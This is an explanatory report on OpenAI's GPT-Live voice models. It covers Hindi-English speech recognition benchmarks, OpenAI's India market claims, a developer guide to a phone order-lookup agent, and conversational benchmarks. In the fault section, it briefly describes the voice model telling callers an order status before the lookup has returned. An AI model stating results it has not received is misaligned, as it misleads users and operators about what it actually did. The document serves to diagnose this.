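Some of the resulting mistakes introduce words from unrelated languages. Josh Talks' *How well does ElevenLabs Scribe v2 understand Indian Speech?* (2026) describes Hindi recordings in which the recogniser wrote part of "provide" in Chinese and replaced "hygiene" with the Korean word for "environment". Such errors affected only 0.14% of the clips across 14 languages, and ordinary misheard words are a much bigger problem.

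### Word error rate

The usual measure of speech recognition is word error rate (WER), which compares the software's transcript with a correct one, called the reference:

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference

A substitution is a wrong word, a deletion is a missing word and an insertion is an extra word. Extra words can push the word error rate above 100%. *Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 295.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini Transcribe on Gujarati.

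Suppose the reference for the meeting sentence has "meeting" and "cancel" in Latin letters and the other five words in Devanagari. Four possible transcripts would score like this:

| Transcript | Errors | WER | Is the meaning right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| मुझे कल की meeting cancel करनी है | 0 | 0% | Yes |
| मुझे कल की मीटिंग कैंसिल करनी है | 2 of 7 | 29% | Yes |
| mujhe kal ki meeting cancel karni hai | 5 of 7 | 71% | Yes |
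| मुझे कल की meeting confirm करनी है | 1 of 7 | 14% | No |

The second transcript scores 29% even though the software misheard nothing. The last one scores half that, but it would confirm a meeting the speaker wanted to cancel.

Numbers cause the same trouble. Josh Talks' *Building Voice of India* (2026) gives the example of a six-word Hindi sentence containing "five hundred". If the software writes "500" instead of the two Hindi words, the sentence gets an error rate of 33%.

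*Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages* (2026) compared two acceptable transcripts of the same speech in 22 languages, one written by people and the other produced by a machine and corrected by people. The two differed by 20.4% on average, so a raw error rate of 20% may reflect spelling differences as much as misrecognized words.

Newer tests therefore accept several spellings of each word, which removes the false errors but leaves the real ones. *SN-WER* (2026), which proposes ignoring differences of script, found that this had less effect on noisy recordings, where more of the mistakes were real.

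### How OpenAI compares with Google and Sarvam

*Vaani Benchmark V1.0* (Pulikodan, Basu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten systems on spontaneous Hindi, using 5,050 recordings of 1,062 people from 102 districts describing photographs. Three people transcribed each recording, and a word counted as wrong only if it matched none of the three transcripts.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had an error rate of 12.3%, and Saaras v3, from the Indian company Sarvam, had 13.1%. Whisper-large-v3, an older OpenAI recogniser, had 26.4%. The human transcribers differed from each other by 6.6%, so a perfect score was not achievable.

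All ten systems replaced English words with wrong ones more often than they did Hindi words. The difference was small for Google's Chirp 3, which got 12.8% of English words and 10.2% of Hindi words wrong. Shrutam-HindiASR, a system built for Hindi, got 28.3% of English words and 12.8% of Hindi words wrong. A system can therefore handle Hindi words fairly well but still do poorly on everyday Hindi speech, which has English mixed in.

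The Voice of India test is larger, with 536 hours of unscripted phone conversations from 36,691 people, and it accepts alternative spellings. Josh Talks, an Indian media platform, built it with the research group AI4Bharat and the university IIT Madras. The August error rates below come from Josh Talks' *How Well Does Microsoft Speech-to-Text Understand Indian Speech?* (2026).

| Language | OpenAI GPT Realtime | Google Gemini 3 Pro | Sarvam Saaras v3 |
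|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 10.3% | 4.7% | 3.8% |
| Bengali | 15.8% | 6.7% | 5.2% |
| Marathi | 20.5% | 8.8% | 6.5% |
| Tamil | 23.6% | 11.7% | 9.1% |
| Bhojpuri | 31.2% | 15.3% | 17.9% |

OpenAI's model made about twice as many mistakes as Google's in every row. But GPT Realtime is older than GPT-Live, and neither test includes GPT-Live-1.1. OpenAI's results have also been improving. GPT-4o Transcribe scored 33.9% on Hindi in the April round.

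Part of the improvement between the two rounds may come from changes in scoring. The Hindi error rate of IndicConformer, an open model, also fell between April and August, from 8.2% to 6.1%. Josh Talks may have accepted more spellings in the second round, which could explain a drop of two points but is unlikely to explain one of more than twenty.

OpenAI's own descriptions are a poor substitute for these tests. OpenAI called one of its earlier transcription models "particularly strong" in Hindi and Bengali. In Josh Talks' tests, OpenAI's transcription models performed well behind Google's and Sarvam's, although Josh Talks may have tested a different version from the one OpenAI described.

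Saaras turns speech into text, so a developer would have to add a language model and a synthetic voice to get something like ChatGPT's voice feature. Sarvam's lead in this table therefore doesn't show that a conversation built on its software would be better.

Human-1, a full-duplex Hindi model based on the French research model Moshi, is a closer match for GPT-Live. Singh, Dhir and colleagues (*Human-1*, 2026) trained it on 26,000 hours of conversation between Hindi speakers. Its speech scored 4.10 for naturalness, against 4.55 for real people. The developers also report that it timed its "mhmm"s more like a person than any other system tested, including commercial ones, but they ran the tests themselves.

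Bhashini, the Indian government's language-technology platform, has a public role that the companies don't. Neither results table includes it, so these tests can't be used to rank its accuracy.

### Getting better results from spoken Hindi

Full sentences are less likely to be misrecognised than single words. In the Voice of India test, Amazon's error rate across languages rose from about 10% on clips longer than five seconds to 19% on clips under two seconds, which offer little context. If ChatGPT asks whether to cancel the meeting, "Haan, kal ki meeting cancel kar do" should be easier to recognise than "haan" alone.

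Noise matters about as much. Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was 13% on the clearest quarter of the recordings and 23% on the worst quarter. Moving away from traffic may help more than choosing a different voice, because the preset voice changes how ChatGPT sounds but probably not how well it understands.

People who speak Bhojpuri or Maithili at home can expect more mistakes than the Hindi figures suggest. Bhogale and colleagues found error rates below 10% across much of the Hindi-speaking north, but higher rates in northern Bihar, where those languages are common.

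It is worth asking ChatGPT to repeat a request before it sends a message or changes a booking, and listening for names, numbers and negatives such as "nahin" ("not"). Josh Talks found that Microsoft's recogniser dropped about 6% of negatives across eight languages, while Sarvam's dropped 1%. In one Hindi clip, "they cannot give them even a little attention" was transcribed as "they can".

Users who find the replies too formal can ask for everyday Hindi with the usual English words left in. OpenAI has no setting for this, so users may need to repeat the request in a new chat.

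### A half-hour test

A shopkeeper in Lucknow who wants to manage appointments by voice could start by trying ten requests from an ordinary week. Each should contain at least one important English word, and some should include a name, a time or a negative. "Rohit ko payment mat bhejna, sirf reminder bhejna" ("Don't send Rohit the payment, just a reminder") is a good test because if the model misses "mat", the first half becomes an instruction to send the payment.

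The shopkeeper then says each request twice, once naturally and once with Hindi words replacing the English ones, so "meeting cancel" becomes "baithak radd". Each version gets a new chat so that the first doesn't help ChatGPT understand the second. The shopkeeper asks ChatGPT to say what it would do, for whom and when, without acting on the request. Asking "when" matters because "kal" can mean either "yesterday" or "tomorrow".

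A request passes if all the answers are right, whatever script appears on the screen. Gupta and colleagues use a similar measure, answer error rate. They ask three questions about each recording and count how often the transcript leads to a different answer from the reference. In their Spanish-English test, a model with a middling word error rate had the best answer error rate because it got small words wrong but kept the meaning.

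Requests that fail in only one version are the informative ones. If mixing languages made no difference, each of these failures would be equally likely in either version. Five failures, all in the mixed version, would then happen by chance about 3% of the time, so they are good evidence of a problem. Three would happen by chance 12.5% of the time, so they are only weak evidence.

The Hindi-only version is not always easier. Few people say "baithak radd karni hai" in a shop, so the model may have been trained on fewer examples of it than of "meeting cancel". The test also covers only one speaker, and a colleague with a different accent could get different results.

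The shopkeeper should also check whether ChatGPT answers in the right language, which is easy to do. In March, the data company Scale AI launched a comparison in which users vote on unlabelled answers from voice models. The website AI Productivity reported that OpenAI's GPT Realtime 1.5 answered in English about 20% of the time when people spoke another language. VentureBeat's *Scale AI launches Voice Showdown* (2026) ranks GPT Realtime seventh of eight models for written answers to spoken prompts. GPT-Live may have fixed the language problem.

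Anyone who also wants a word error rate has to clean up both transcripts first. *Model-Agnostic and Language-Agnostic Voice Pipeline Improvement for the Agriculture Domain* (2026) describes a routine for Hindi that removes punctuation, turns digits into words and merges letters that differ only by a dot. English words should count as correct in either script. GPT-Live takes in audio directly, so a mistake in the written transcript doesn't prove that the voice model misunderstood.

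### What Raji said about India

Vijaye Raji, OpenAI's chief technology officer of applications, said in an interview that India is shaping how the company develops its products. Business Standard published the interview on 16 October 2026, the day after the release. Raji was in Bengaluru for an OpenAI developer event.

Raji said OpenAI is exploring a distinct version of its products for India. The reasons are that many Indians prefer to use ChatGPT by voice, far more of them have Android phones than iPhones, and their connections often drop.

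Raji also said that OpenAI is studying conversations that mix Hindi and English, and that GPT-Live-1.1 understands them better. The company plans to extend voice to India's other major languages, starting with the most widely used. The pace will depend on training data, which OpenAI gets partly from Indian companies that supply licensed recordings.

Human-1 used 26,000 hours of data, which gives some idea of how much a single language can require. OpenAI may need less because it can build on a model that already speaks many languages. Raji gave no dates, and the article doesn't name any languages.

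Indian companies already use OpenAI's technology for voice services. Raji gave the example of JioHotstar, a streaming service where viewers can ask about a particular over in a cricket match.

### Is India the largest market?

Some reports call India ChatGPT's second-largest market and others call it the largest. The difference is mostly a matter of dates.

In February 2026, OpenAI said that India had more than 100 million weekly users, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the country the second-largest market after the United States. India was still second on 27 June, when Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI hires Uber India's chief as its first managing director*, reported that OpenAI had appointed Prabhjeet Singh to lead its Indian business.

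On 3 November, EconoTimes' *ET Says India Has Most ChatGPT Weekly Active Users* (2026) reported that India had moved into first place by weekly active users, citing India's Economic Times. Altman has since also put India ahead of the United States, according to a 16 November report in Madhyamam, a Malayalam-language newspaper. On 17 November, Pragya Misra, another OpenAI executive, wrote that "India is ChatGPT's largest country".

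All these claims come from OpenAI, and the recent ones include no user numbers. Prabhjeet Singh said that India's users had doubled since January. OpenAI has not published the January figure, but if it was close to February's 100 million, a rough guess is that India now has about 200 million weekly users, a sixth of the 1.2 billion that Raji gave for the whole world.

Raji said the number of users in India had doubled in a year. Both statements can be true if that number barely changed between October 2025 and January 2026, or if both men were rounding.

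India has the most weekly ChatGPT users, but it may not bring in the most revenue. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026) reported that Prabhjeet Singh also spoke of the difficulty of turning users into paying subscribers. OpenAI had given a free year of its cheap Go plan to Indians who signed up from 4 November 2025, so the first of those subscriptions ran out in the same week as the announcement.

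### How much India has shaped the release

The best evidence for Raji's claim is the Go plan, though it has little to do with voice. OpenAI launched the plan first in India, in August 2025, for less than five dollars a month, according to *OpenAI：印度反超美国，成 ChatGPT 最大消费者市场* (杨, 2026), and later offered it worldwide.

OpenAI also lets Indian businesses keep their data and run its models inside India, according to Rediff's *OpenAI India Head On How AI Is Moving Beyond Experiments* (2026). 凤凰网's *印度ChatGPT周活跃用户超美国，登顶全球最大市场* (2026) reported that OpenAI is working with the Tata group on data centres and may soon announce something involving UPI, India's instant-payment system.

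The new leadership is weaker evidence. Prabhjeet Singh was due to start in September, weeks before the release, so he can't have had much influence on it. Misra became head of business development for India and South Asia in November, according to Rediff's *Pragya Misra To Lead OpenAI's Business Development In India* (2026). Both appointments show that OpenAI wants to sell more in India, but they reveal little about who decides what the voice model can do.

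The doubling of users gives OpenAI a good reason to adapt its products to India, but it doesn't show that the company has done so either.

India's share of the voice release is modest. Hindi got two of the 13 new voices, no more than any other non-English language. India would have more new voices than Germany if OpenAI had allocated them by number of users. In the 2011 census, about 44% of Indians gave Hindi or one of its dialects as their first language, so most Indians have a different one. OpenAI's help page lists no voice for Bengali, Marathi or Tamil.

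The India version is still only an idea. OpenAI's October release note doesn't mention Android or weak connections. Full-duplex conversation may work poorly on weak connections because the phone has to send audio continuously, so someone on a patchy rural network might do better with Dictation.

Raji claimed that GPT-Live-1.1 understands mixed speech better. This fits what OpenAI says about Indian users, and the company has good reason to improve this. But Raji was speaking at an event for Indian developers, and Business Standard reported no figures to support the claim.

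Raji's praise may not apply to most Indian users. Free users and those on Go, the plan OpenAI launched first in India, get Quip instead of the larger model Raji praised, and OpenAI hasn't said whether Quip handles mixed speech as well. Free and Go users should run the ten-sentence test on their own accounts before relying on reviews from Plus subscribers.

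## Building a voice application with GPT-Live-1.1

Suppose a bicycle shop wants GPT-Live-1.1 to answer calls from customers about their parcels. A caller reads out an order number, and the software looks it up and gives the delivery date. OpenAI supplies the voice, but the shop's developer has to supply the order lookup, the rules about what information each caller may hear, and a way to recover from errors.

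### What changed on 19 November

Of the improvements 自由時報 reported, better recognition of letters and digits should help the shop most. Better pronunciation and a steadier accent matter more on a line that serves callers in several languages.

The newspaper gave no error rates, and order numbers leave little room for error. If the model gets each character right 98% of the time, it will get an eight-character number entirely right in about 85% of calls. At 99% per character, that rises to 92%. (This assumes that one mistake doesn't make another more likely.)

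The release also added a standby mode. The developer picks a time between 5 and 60 seconds, and when neither side has spoken for that long, the model stops computing but the connection stays open. The model starts again when somebody speaks. Standby costs two cents a minute instead of five. GPT-Live-1 also has standby mode, at the same prices.

### Opening a session and choosing a voice

A session is one open connection between the shop's software and the model. OpenAI recommends WebRTC, the technology browsers use for live audio, for websites, mobile apps and servers. WebSockets, which carry audio and control messages over a single connection, also work. Either way, the API key belongs on the shop's server, because anyone who copied it from a web page could run up charges on the shop's account.

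With a WebSocket, the software connects, sends its settings and waits for a "session started" message before it sends any sound, according to OpenAI. The bicycle shop's settings could look like this:

```json
{
  "model": "gpt-live-1.1",
  "instructions": "You answer the phone for a bicycle shop...",
  "audio": { "output": { "voice": "willow" } },
  "delegation": {
    "type": "responses",
    "responses": {
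      "model": "gpt-6-luna",
      "instructions": "Use find_order. Report only what it returns.",
      "tools": [{
        "type": "function",
        "name": "find_order",
        "parameters": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "order_number": { "type": "string" },
            "postcode": { "type": "string" }
          },
          "required": ["order_number", "postcode"],
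          "additionalProperties": false
        },
        "strict": true
      }]
    }
  }
}
```

The order number is a string, meaning text, because a numeric field would drop the zeros at the start of "00417".

OpenAI's sample code requests GPT-Live-1, so a developer who copies it unchanged will get the older model. The new one appears as "gpt-live-1.1" in OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*. The guides describe the settings for GPT-Live-1, so each setting is worth checking on the new model before taking real calls.

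Willow is an Irish English voice. GPT-Live-1 uses the Marin voice by default. Developers can't change the voice during a session, so a bilingual line needs one voice that sounds acceptable in both languages.

The shop can also design its own voice by describing it in writing. The description covers how the voice sounds, such as its age, accent and pitch, while the session instructions cover how the assistant behaves. The developer also supplies sample text in the language the voice will speak, or in both languages for a bilingual voice. OpenAI says that creating the voice is free and that calls using it are charged at the normal rate.

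OpenAI's samples include a designed voice for a Hindi tutor with a Delhi accent. But GPT-Live-1's custom voices officially support only English accents, so a Hindi line needs listening tests before it's used. For a voice based on a recording, such as the shop owner's, OpenAI asks customers to contact its sales team about eligibility.

### Telling the model how to talk

The session accepts up to 16,384 tokens of instructions (the pieces of text a model processes, often shorter than a word). OpenAI advises keeping these instructions short and putting detailed procedures in the backend's prompt. OpenAI's template has separate headings for listening sounds, interruptions and delegation, and developers should keep the headings and edit the text under them.

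The shop might ask for a calm voice, an unhurried pace and answers of one or two sentences. On the phone, a long silence can sound like a dropped call. In its sample prompt for slow speech, OpenAI asks the model to stretch syllables instead of adding long pauses. The shop could also tell the model to read order numbers back one character at a time, even if it says everything else at normal speed.

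A separate instruction covers patience. The model should wait when a caller says "hang on, it's in my email," and it shouldn't treat barking in the background as a new request.

Callers expect whoever answers the phone to speak first, but GPT-Live may not. OpenAI's workaround is to put the greeting in the opening settings and send it again once the session has started. Even then, the model may paraphrase the greeting or stay silent. If the business has to tell callers that it records calls, playing a recorded clip is safer because the wording is exact every time.

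### Connecting the order system

The developer has to choose who runs the backend model. With Responses delegation, named after OpenAI's Responses API, OpenAI runs the model and passes the conversation to it. This suits a new phone line with simple lookups. With client delegation, the developer runs their own model or agent, which suits developers who already have a text agent or want to check results before the voice model receives them.

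With client delegation, the request that reaches the shop's software contains an ID and a time but no question, according to OpenAI. The software has to infer the caller's question from the transcript, which may still be missing the end of the sentence.

Leaving out the delegation setting can have different results in different software. By default, the session uses client delegation. In Pipecat, a framework for building voice agents, a session without the setting has no backend and declines every delegated request. A phone line set up this way could greet callers but not look up their orders. LiveKit uses Responses delegation by default.

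With Responses delegation, a lookup goes like this:

1. The caller gives an order number and postcode, and the voice model delegates the question.
2. The backend model asks for find_order with those two details.
3. The shop's software checks that they match, runs the search and returns the result under the same call ID.
4. The software tells the backend to continue.
5. The backend writes a short answer, and the voice model says it.

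Step 4 is easy to miss. Returning the result doesn't restart the backend, so without the separate command, the lookup succeeds but the caller never hears the result.

The voice prompt should describe in plain language what the backend can do, such as finding orders and changing delivery dates, and when to use it. The voice model should delegate to the backend when a user gives a new order number, corrects a postcode or says "yes" to a proposed delivery date, but not when the user greets it or asks it to repeat the last answer.

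OpenAI's guides differ on how to word the delegation instruction. The prompting guide for GPT-Live-1 tells developers to have the model generate its special delegation marker and advises against the words "delegate to the backend", but the sample prompt in *Migrate to GPT-Live* uses almost exactly those words. A developer on GPT-Live-1.1 could test both versions on the same 20 requests and count the lookups each one triggers.

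**Permission rules belong in the shop's software, because a prompt can't enforce them.** The voice model might refuse to change a stranger's order while the backend changes it anyway, so a test has to check the order record as well as the spoken answer.

### Connecting a phone line

Phone calls reach the model through SIP, a standard for setting up calls over the internet. Developers can connect a phone provider directly, using OpenAI's *Telephony and SIP*, or go through a partner. OpenAI lists Twilio for incoming and outgoing calls and Telnyx for outgoing ones. LiveKit and Pipecat suit developers who already use those frameworks. Software written for OpenAI's older Realtime models may not work with GPT-Live, so developers need to check existing phone integrations before switching models.

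All API customers have been able to make outgoing calls through SIP since 2 November. The shop could call people about a delayed parcel, but it would have to handle voicemail. The backend normally receives no audio from the call, so it can't detect the beep. OpenAI suggests sending a copy of the audio to a second model to detect recorded greetings. That model costs extra, and it can mistake the "hello" at the start of a recorded greeting for a person answering.

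The number of simultaneous calls is also limited. For GPT-Live-1, OpenAI lists limits from 25 sessions on the lowest paid tier to 500 on the highest. A large retailer could reach the 25-session limit during a sale, though a small shop is unlikely to. These figures are based on five account tiers, which OpenAI replaced with three in October, so developers should check the current limit in their own account.

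The application also needs to close the connection when a conversation ends, because neither the model's goodbye nor muting the microphone closes it. A session left open by mistake costs $3 an hour at the full rate.

### Faults and how they show

When the model answers before a lookup returns, the mistake is hard to notice because the answer sounds like a good one. The caller hears "It's out for delivery", and the transcript looks normal. Developers can detect this by comparing the transcript with the lookup log to see whether the answer came before the result. Timestamps in GPT-Live's transcripts are approximate, so a gap of a fraction of a second proves little, but a gap of five seconds is a clear sign.

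The template's rule against guessing should make early answers rarer. If the shop can't accept any early answers, its software can check each reply before playing it, but callers will then wait longer every time.

Misheard order numbers usually show up as "no order found" or as callers repeating themselves. It is worse when the wrong number belongs to another customer, but requiring a matching postcode catches most of these errors before the caller hears anything about the other order. "B" and "D" are easy to confuse on the phone because many phone lines cut off the higher frequencies that help tell them apart. OpenAI advises asking only about the doubtful character instead of making the caller repeat the whole number.

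GPT-Live-1 also supports keyword biasing, which makes the model more likely to recognise words the developer lists in advance. This probably helps more with brand names than with order numbers, since a shop can't usefully list every possible number. On a website, the caller can type the number, and the software can send it straight to the backend.

To measure the problem, the developer can have people read 100 known order numbers over real phone lines and compare them with the numbers the backend searched for. Even if all 100 are right, the true error rate could be as high as 3%.

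If standby starts too early, the model may miss the first word after a pause, so that "B 1450" becomes "1450", or reply slowly when the caller returns. Slow lookups need a separate test. 自由時報 described standby as lasting until someone speaks, so it is unclear whether a result that arrives during standby wakes the model. If it doesn't, the caller will hear the delivery date only after speaking again. If a fault goes away when the developer repeats the same call with standby set to 60 seconds, standby is the likely cause.

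OpenAI checks the backend's settings after the session has started, so a mistake in a tool definition produces an error message but doesn't end the call. The application keeps answering the caller but can't look anything up. An alert on that error will help developers find the problem sooner than customer complaints would.

Dropped connections are riskier when the software can change orders as well as read them. If the connection fails just after the software requests a refund, it should check whether the refund went through before trying again, or the customer may be refunded twice. GPT-Live can resume a conversation from a stored recording, which OpenAI keeps for 30 days, but storage is off by default.

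On very long calls, the model summarises the older parts of the conversation and may leave out details, so the shop's software should save the order number itself.

### What a call costs

Silence counts as active time, and so does waiting for the backend, according to OpenAI. The seconds before standby starts therefore cost the full rate:

Voice cost = (active seconds × $0.05 + standby seconds × $0.02) / 60

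A ten-minute call costs $0.50 without standby. Suppose the caller goes silent four times, for a minute each, to look for an email or fetch a parcel, and standby starts after 10 seconds of silence. Each silence is then billed at the full rate for 10 seconds and spent on standby for the other 50.

| Part of the call | Time | Rate per minute | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking, and silence before standby | 6 min 40 s | $0.05 | $0.33 |
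| Standby | 3 min 20 s | $0.02 | $0.07 |
| Voice total | 10 min | | $0.40 |

Setting standby to 5 seconds would save only one more cent. At 30 seconds the call would cost $0.44, so a shop that has trouble with early standby can afford a longer limit. With a 10-second limit, standby saves nothing on a call whose pauses are all shorter than that.

The backend costs extra. If it reads 12,000 tokens and writes 600 during the call, at standard prices GPT-6 Luna would add about 0.15 cents, GPT-6 Sol 3 cents and GPT-6 Astra 15 cents. More reasoning raises the cost because the model writes more tokens. OpenAI charges no tool fee for searching the shop's own database, but each web search costs one cent plus the price of the tokens it brings in. The phone provider charges separately.

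A more expensive backend can pay for itself by shortening the call, because each minute saved is five cents less to pay. In this example, GPT-6 Sol would have to shorten the call by 34 seconds to offset its higher price. That seems unlikely for a simple order lookup, but it could happen if Luna kept failing and the caller had to explain everything again.

Giving the model information before the call starts also saves time. If the caller's phone number matches an account and the caller passes any identity check the shop requires, the software can include the latest order in the opening settings.

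OpenAI charges for 15 seconds when it creates a WebRTC session, then counts those seconds towards the conversation. A website that opens a session when the page loads could therefore waste 1.25 cents on a visitor who never speaks.

### When another design fits better

GPT-Live suits conversations in which people interrupt and change their minds. Yelp, whose phone agent takes restaurant bookings and food orders, told OpenAI that callers now speak in fuller sentences. Tony Stoyanov, technology chief at a company that handles patient calls, said that replacing a chain of models with GPT-Live removed 23,000 lines of code. OpenAI chose both statements for its launch post, which probably leaves out customers who had more trouble.

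OpenAI's Realtime models take turns with the user, which gives the developer more control than GPT-Live does. A push-to-talk app can signal to a Realtime model exactly when the user has finished, whereas the GPT-Live model controls when it speaks. Realtime models also accept images directly.

The price comparison depends on how much the model and the caller each speak. At OpenAI's list prices, a minute of speech from GPT-Realtime-2.1 costs 7.7 cents and a minute from the caller costs 1.9 cents. Silence normally costs nothing, because the software filters it out. But the model reprocesses the whole conversation at every turn, and the price of this depends on caching, a discount for text and sound it has already processed.

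For the same ten-minute call, assume three minutes of speech from each side in 12 equal exchanges.

| Option | Cost of the call | Main extra costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Live-1.1 without standby | $0.50 | Backend and tools |
| GPT-Live-1.1, standby after 10 s | $0.40 | Backend and tools |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | $0.30 to $1.24 | Text tokens and tools |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 mini | $0.10 to $0.39 | Text tokens and tools |

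The low Realtime figures are for calls where all the repeated audio is cached, and the high figures are for calls where none of it is. OpenAI doesn't guarantee caching, so real calls will fall somewhere in between. The gap widens in longer conversations because each turn repeats more audio. The mini model is the cheapest option here and may be good enough for a phone line that only reads out delivery dates, though OpenAI warns that it is weaker at following instructions and using tools.

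A chain of separate models is the better choice when someone has to approve every word. A pharmacy giving dosage instructions, for example, can check the complete text before a synthetic voice reads it. With GPT-Live, the pharmacy can do this only if its software holds back the audio, which loses much of the model's speed. A chain also lets the developer replace one part at a time. OpenAI's live transcription, the first stage of the chain, costs 1.7 cents a minute, or 17 cents for the ten-minute call, and the text model and the voice cost extra.

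OpenAI sells a dedicated live translation model for 3.4 cents a minute, about a third less than GPT-Live. Large companies that don't want to build their own agent can ask about OpenAI Presence, a service for business agents that uses GPT-Live-1 for voice.

Google's Live API competes directly with GPT-Live. According to Google's *Session management with Live API*, audio sessions end after 15 minutes unless the developer turns on compression of the earlier conversation, which removes the limit. GPT-Live shortens its history automatically. The shop can compare prices by running the same ten-minute call on both services, with the same silences and order lookup.

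## Testing whether conversation has improved

The bicycle shop also needs to know which voice model handles calls better. GPT-Live-1, released in July, did much better than Advanced Voice Mode in most published tests. OpenAI says GPT-Live-1.1 is better still, but its launch announcements include no scores, so a team that wants evidence will have to run its own test calls.

### What "better" can mean

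A caller reads out an order number, pauses to find the last two digits, hears the delivery date and interrupts to ask about a second parcel. A new model could improve that call in several ways.

| What could improve | How testers measure it |
|---|---|
| Reply delay | Seconds from the caller's last word to the model's first sound |
| False interruptions | How often the model speaks during a pause, or stops because of a noise |
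| Recovery when the caller cuts in | Seconds until the model stops, and whether it then answers the new question |
| Correct answers | Share of questions it gets right |
| Completed tasks | Whether the order or booking ends up as the caller wanted |
| Preference | Which of two conversations people choose |

Some of these conflict, because a model that replies sooner is more likely to cut the caller off.

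A model can also do well on some of these measures by saying nothing. *DuplexWorld* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial voice models, but not GPT-Live, on simulated phone calls and walking directions. It notes that a system that never acts would score almost perfectly for ignoring distractions and respectably for turn-taking. The models that were best at conversation were not the best at finishing tasks, and even the top system, Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, finished only 49%.

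### Delay and interruptions on a real phone

The most detailed independent timings come from Agora's *OpenAI Didn’t Publish GPT-Live’s Latency. So We Measured It* (2026). The day after the July launch, Agora's engineers played recorded English speech to ChatGPT on an iPhone through an artificial mouth, a lab device that makes every trial sound the same. They ran each condition 30 times and measured the delays from the audio recordings.

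| | GPT-Live-1 | Advanced Voice Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Typical reply delay | About 1.1 s | About 1.3 s |
| Delay exceeded by one reply in ten | About 1.2 s | 2.3 s |
| Time to stop when interrupted | About 1.4 s | About 0.9 s |
| Stopped wrongly for background speech | 0 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Answered background voices unprompted | 4 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The typical reply came only 0.2 seconds sooner. Users are more likely to notice that the long waits have gone, since one reply in ten from Advanced Voice Mode took more than 2.3 seconds.

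GPT-Live-1 was half a second slower to stop when someone interrupted it. Agora thinks the model uses some of that time to check whether the sound is a real interruption, though the network and the phone also add to the delay. People used to Advanced Voice Mode may feel the new model talks over them, but it is much less likely to stop because of a television in the next room.

However, GPT-Live-1 may reply to background voices, such as those on a television. In a noisy room where nobody was talking to ChatGPT, it did so in 4 of 30 ten-second periods, while the older modes stayed silent.

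GPT-Live-1 also slowed down less than Advanced Voice Mode on a bad connection. When Agora dropped 10% of the data going from the phone to OpenAI, GPT-Live-1's typical delay grew by 0.3 seconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for Advanced Voice Mode.

Agora acknowledges that it has a reason to emphasize delay and packet loss, because it sells network services for voice applications. It also tested with one phone in one place during launch week. The larger differences should still appear under other conditions, but 4 in 30 is a rough figure.

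Reply delay ends at the model's first word, even if the model is only saying "let me check that". A caller may therefore wait longer than 1.1 seconds for an answer from a system with a reply delay of 1.1 seconds. Agora recommends timing the first sound, the first useful words and the end of the answer separately.

### OpenAI's July results

OpenAI compared GPT-Live-1 with Advanced Voice Mode on two sets of hard questions. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* gives the scores for GPT-Live-1 at its High setting:

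| Test | GPT-Live-1 | Advanced Voice Mode |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA: graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics | 84.2% | 45.3% |
| BrowseComp: facts that are hard to find on the web | 75.2% | 0.7% |

GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Advanced Voice Mode failed almost every time on BrowseComp, so the July result is closer to a new ability than an improvement.

These scores measure the whole system, and the backend model probably accounts for most of the improvement. The 39-point difference on GPQA largely reflects the gap between GPT-5.5 Thinking and the much older model behind Advanced Voice Mode. Someone asking a chemistry question still benefits, but the difference is weak evidence that the voice model listens better.

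OpenAI also reported that GPT-Live-1 beat Advanced Voice Mode on τ³-Voice Telecom, which simulates calls to a phone company's support line. OpenAI used an internal version of the test, in which one of its reasoning models helped play the customer, so the scores shouldn't be compared with those on public leaderboards. Delegation could help on this test too.

The preference test comes closer to measuring the conversation itself. The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time* reports that people preferred GPT-Live-1 to Advanced Voice Mode 75.7% of the time, and GPT-Live-1 mini 69.2% of the time. Some of them could still have been choosing better answers rather than better conversation. OpenAI doesn't say in its launch post how many people took part or whether they knew which system they were using.

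The result for mini is good news for free users. Neither figure compares the two new models directly, but if preferences work roughly like chess ratings, about 58% of people would choose GPT-Live-1 over mini. This small advantage may not hold for GPT-Live-1.1 and Quip.

### The 30-point gain in September

In September, OpenAI compared GPT-Live-1 with GPT-Realtime-2.1, its turn-based model for developers. GPT-Live-1 scored 30 percentage points higher on Full-Duplex-Bench, a family of tests covering pauses, turn-taking, interruptions and listening sounds. With GPT-6 Astra as its backend, it also ranked first on τ³, which uses customer-service tasks for airlines, shops and phone companies.

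An independent version of Full-Duplex-Bench shows almost no gain from GPT-Realtime-2.1 to GPT-Live-1. In Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, GPT-Realtime-2.1 scores 95.7% at high effort, while GPT-Live-1 scores 97.3% with GPT-6 Sol as its backend and 94.9% with Astra.

No model can beat 95.7% by 30 points, so the two tests must differ. According to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, its version checks four things:

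- whether the model stays quiet during a pause
- whether it takes its turn
- whether it responds to an interruption
- whether it carries on talking after a "yeah" or "mm-hmm"

OpenAI's tests also include background speech and remarks meant for somebody else. Agora found its biggest difference on background speech, so background speech may account for much of the 30 points. A company whose customers call from quiet rooms could see a much smaller benefit.

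### What Full-Duplex-Bench-v3 tests

People rarely speak to a phone agent in finished sentences. For *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 100 recordings from 12 people who hesitated, paused, started again or corrected themselves. In one kind of request, the speaker asks for a flight to New York and changes the destination to Boston before finishing the sentence.

The voice model has to use software tools for tasks such as searching for flights, converting currency and checking an order. The tools are simulated and respond instantly, so any delay comes from the system being tested. A task counts as complete only if the model makes exactly the right requests with the right details.

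| System, spring 2026 | Tasks completed | Spoke before the user finished | Used a filler phrase | Seconds to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 60% | 13.5% | 16.9% | 6.9 |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 54% | 19.2% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 49% | 14.1% | 8.9% | 7.3 |
| Chain of three OpenAI models | 45% | 33.0% | 26.9% | 10.1 |
| Grok | 43% | 25.5% | 44.3% | 6.7 |
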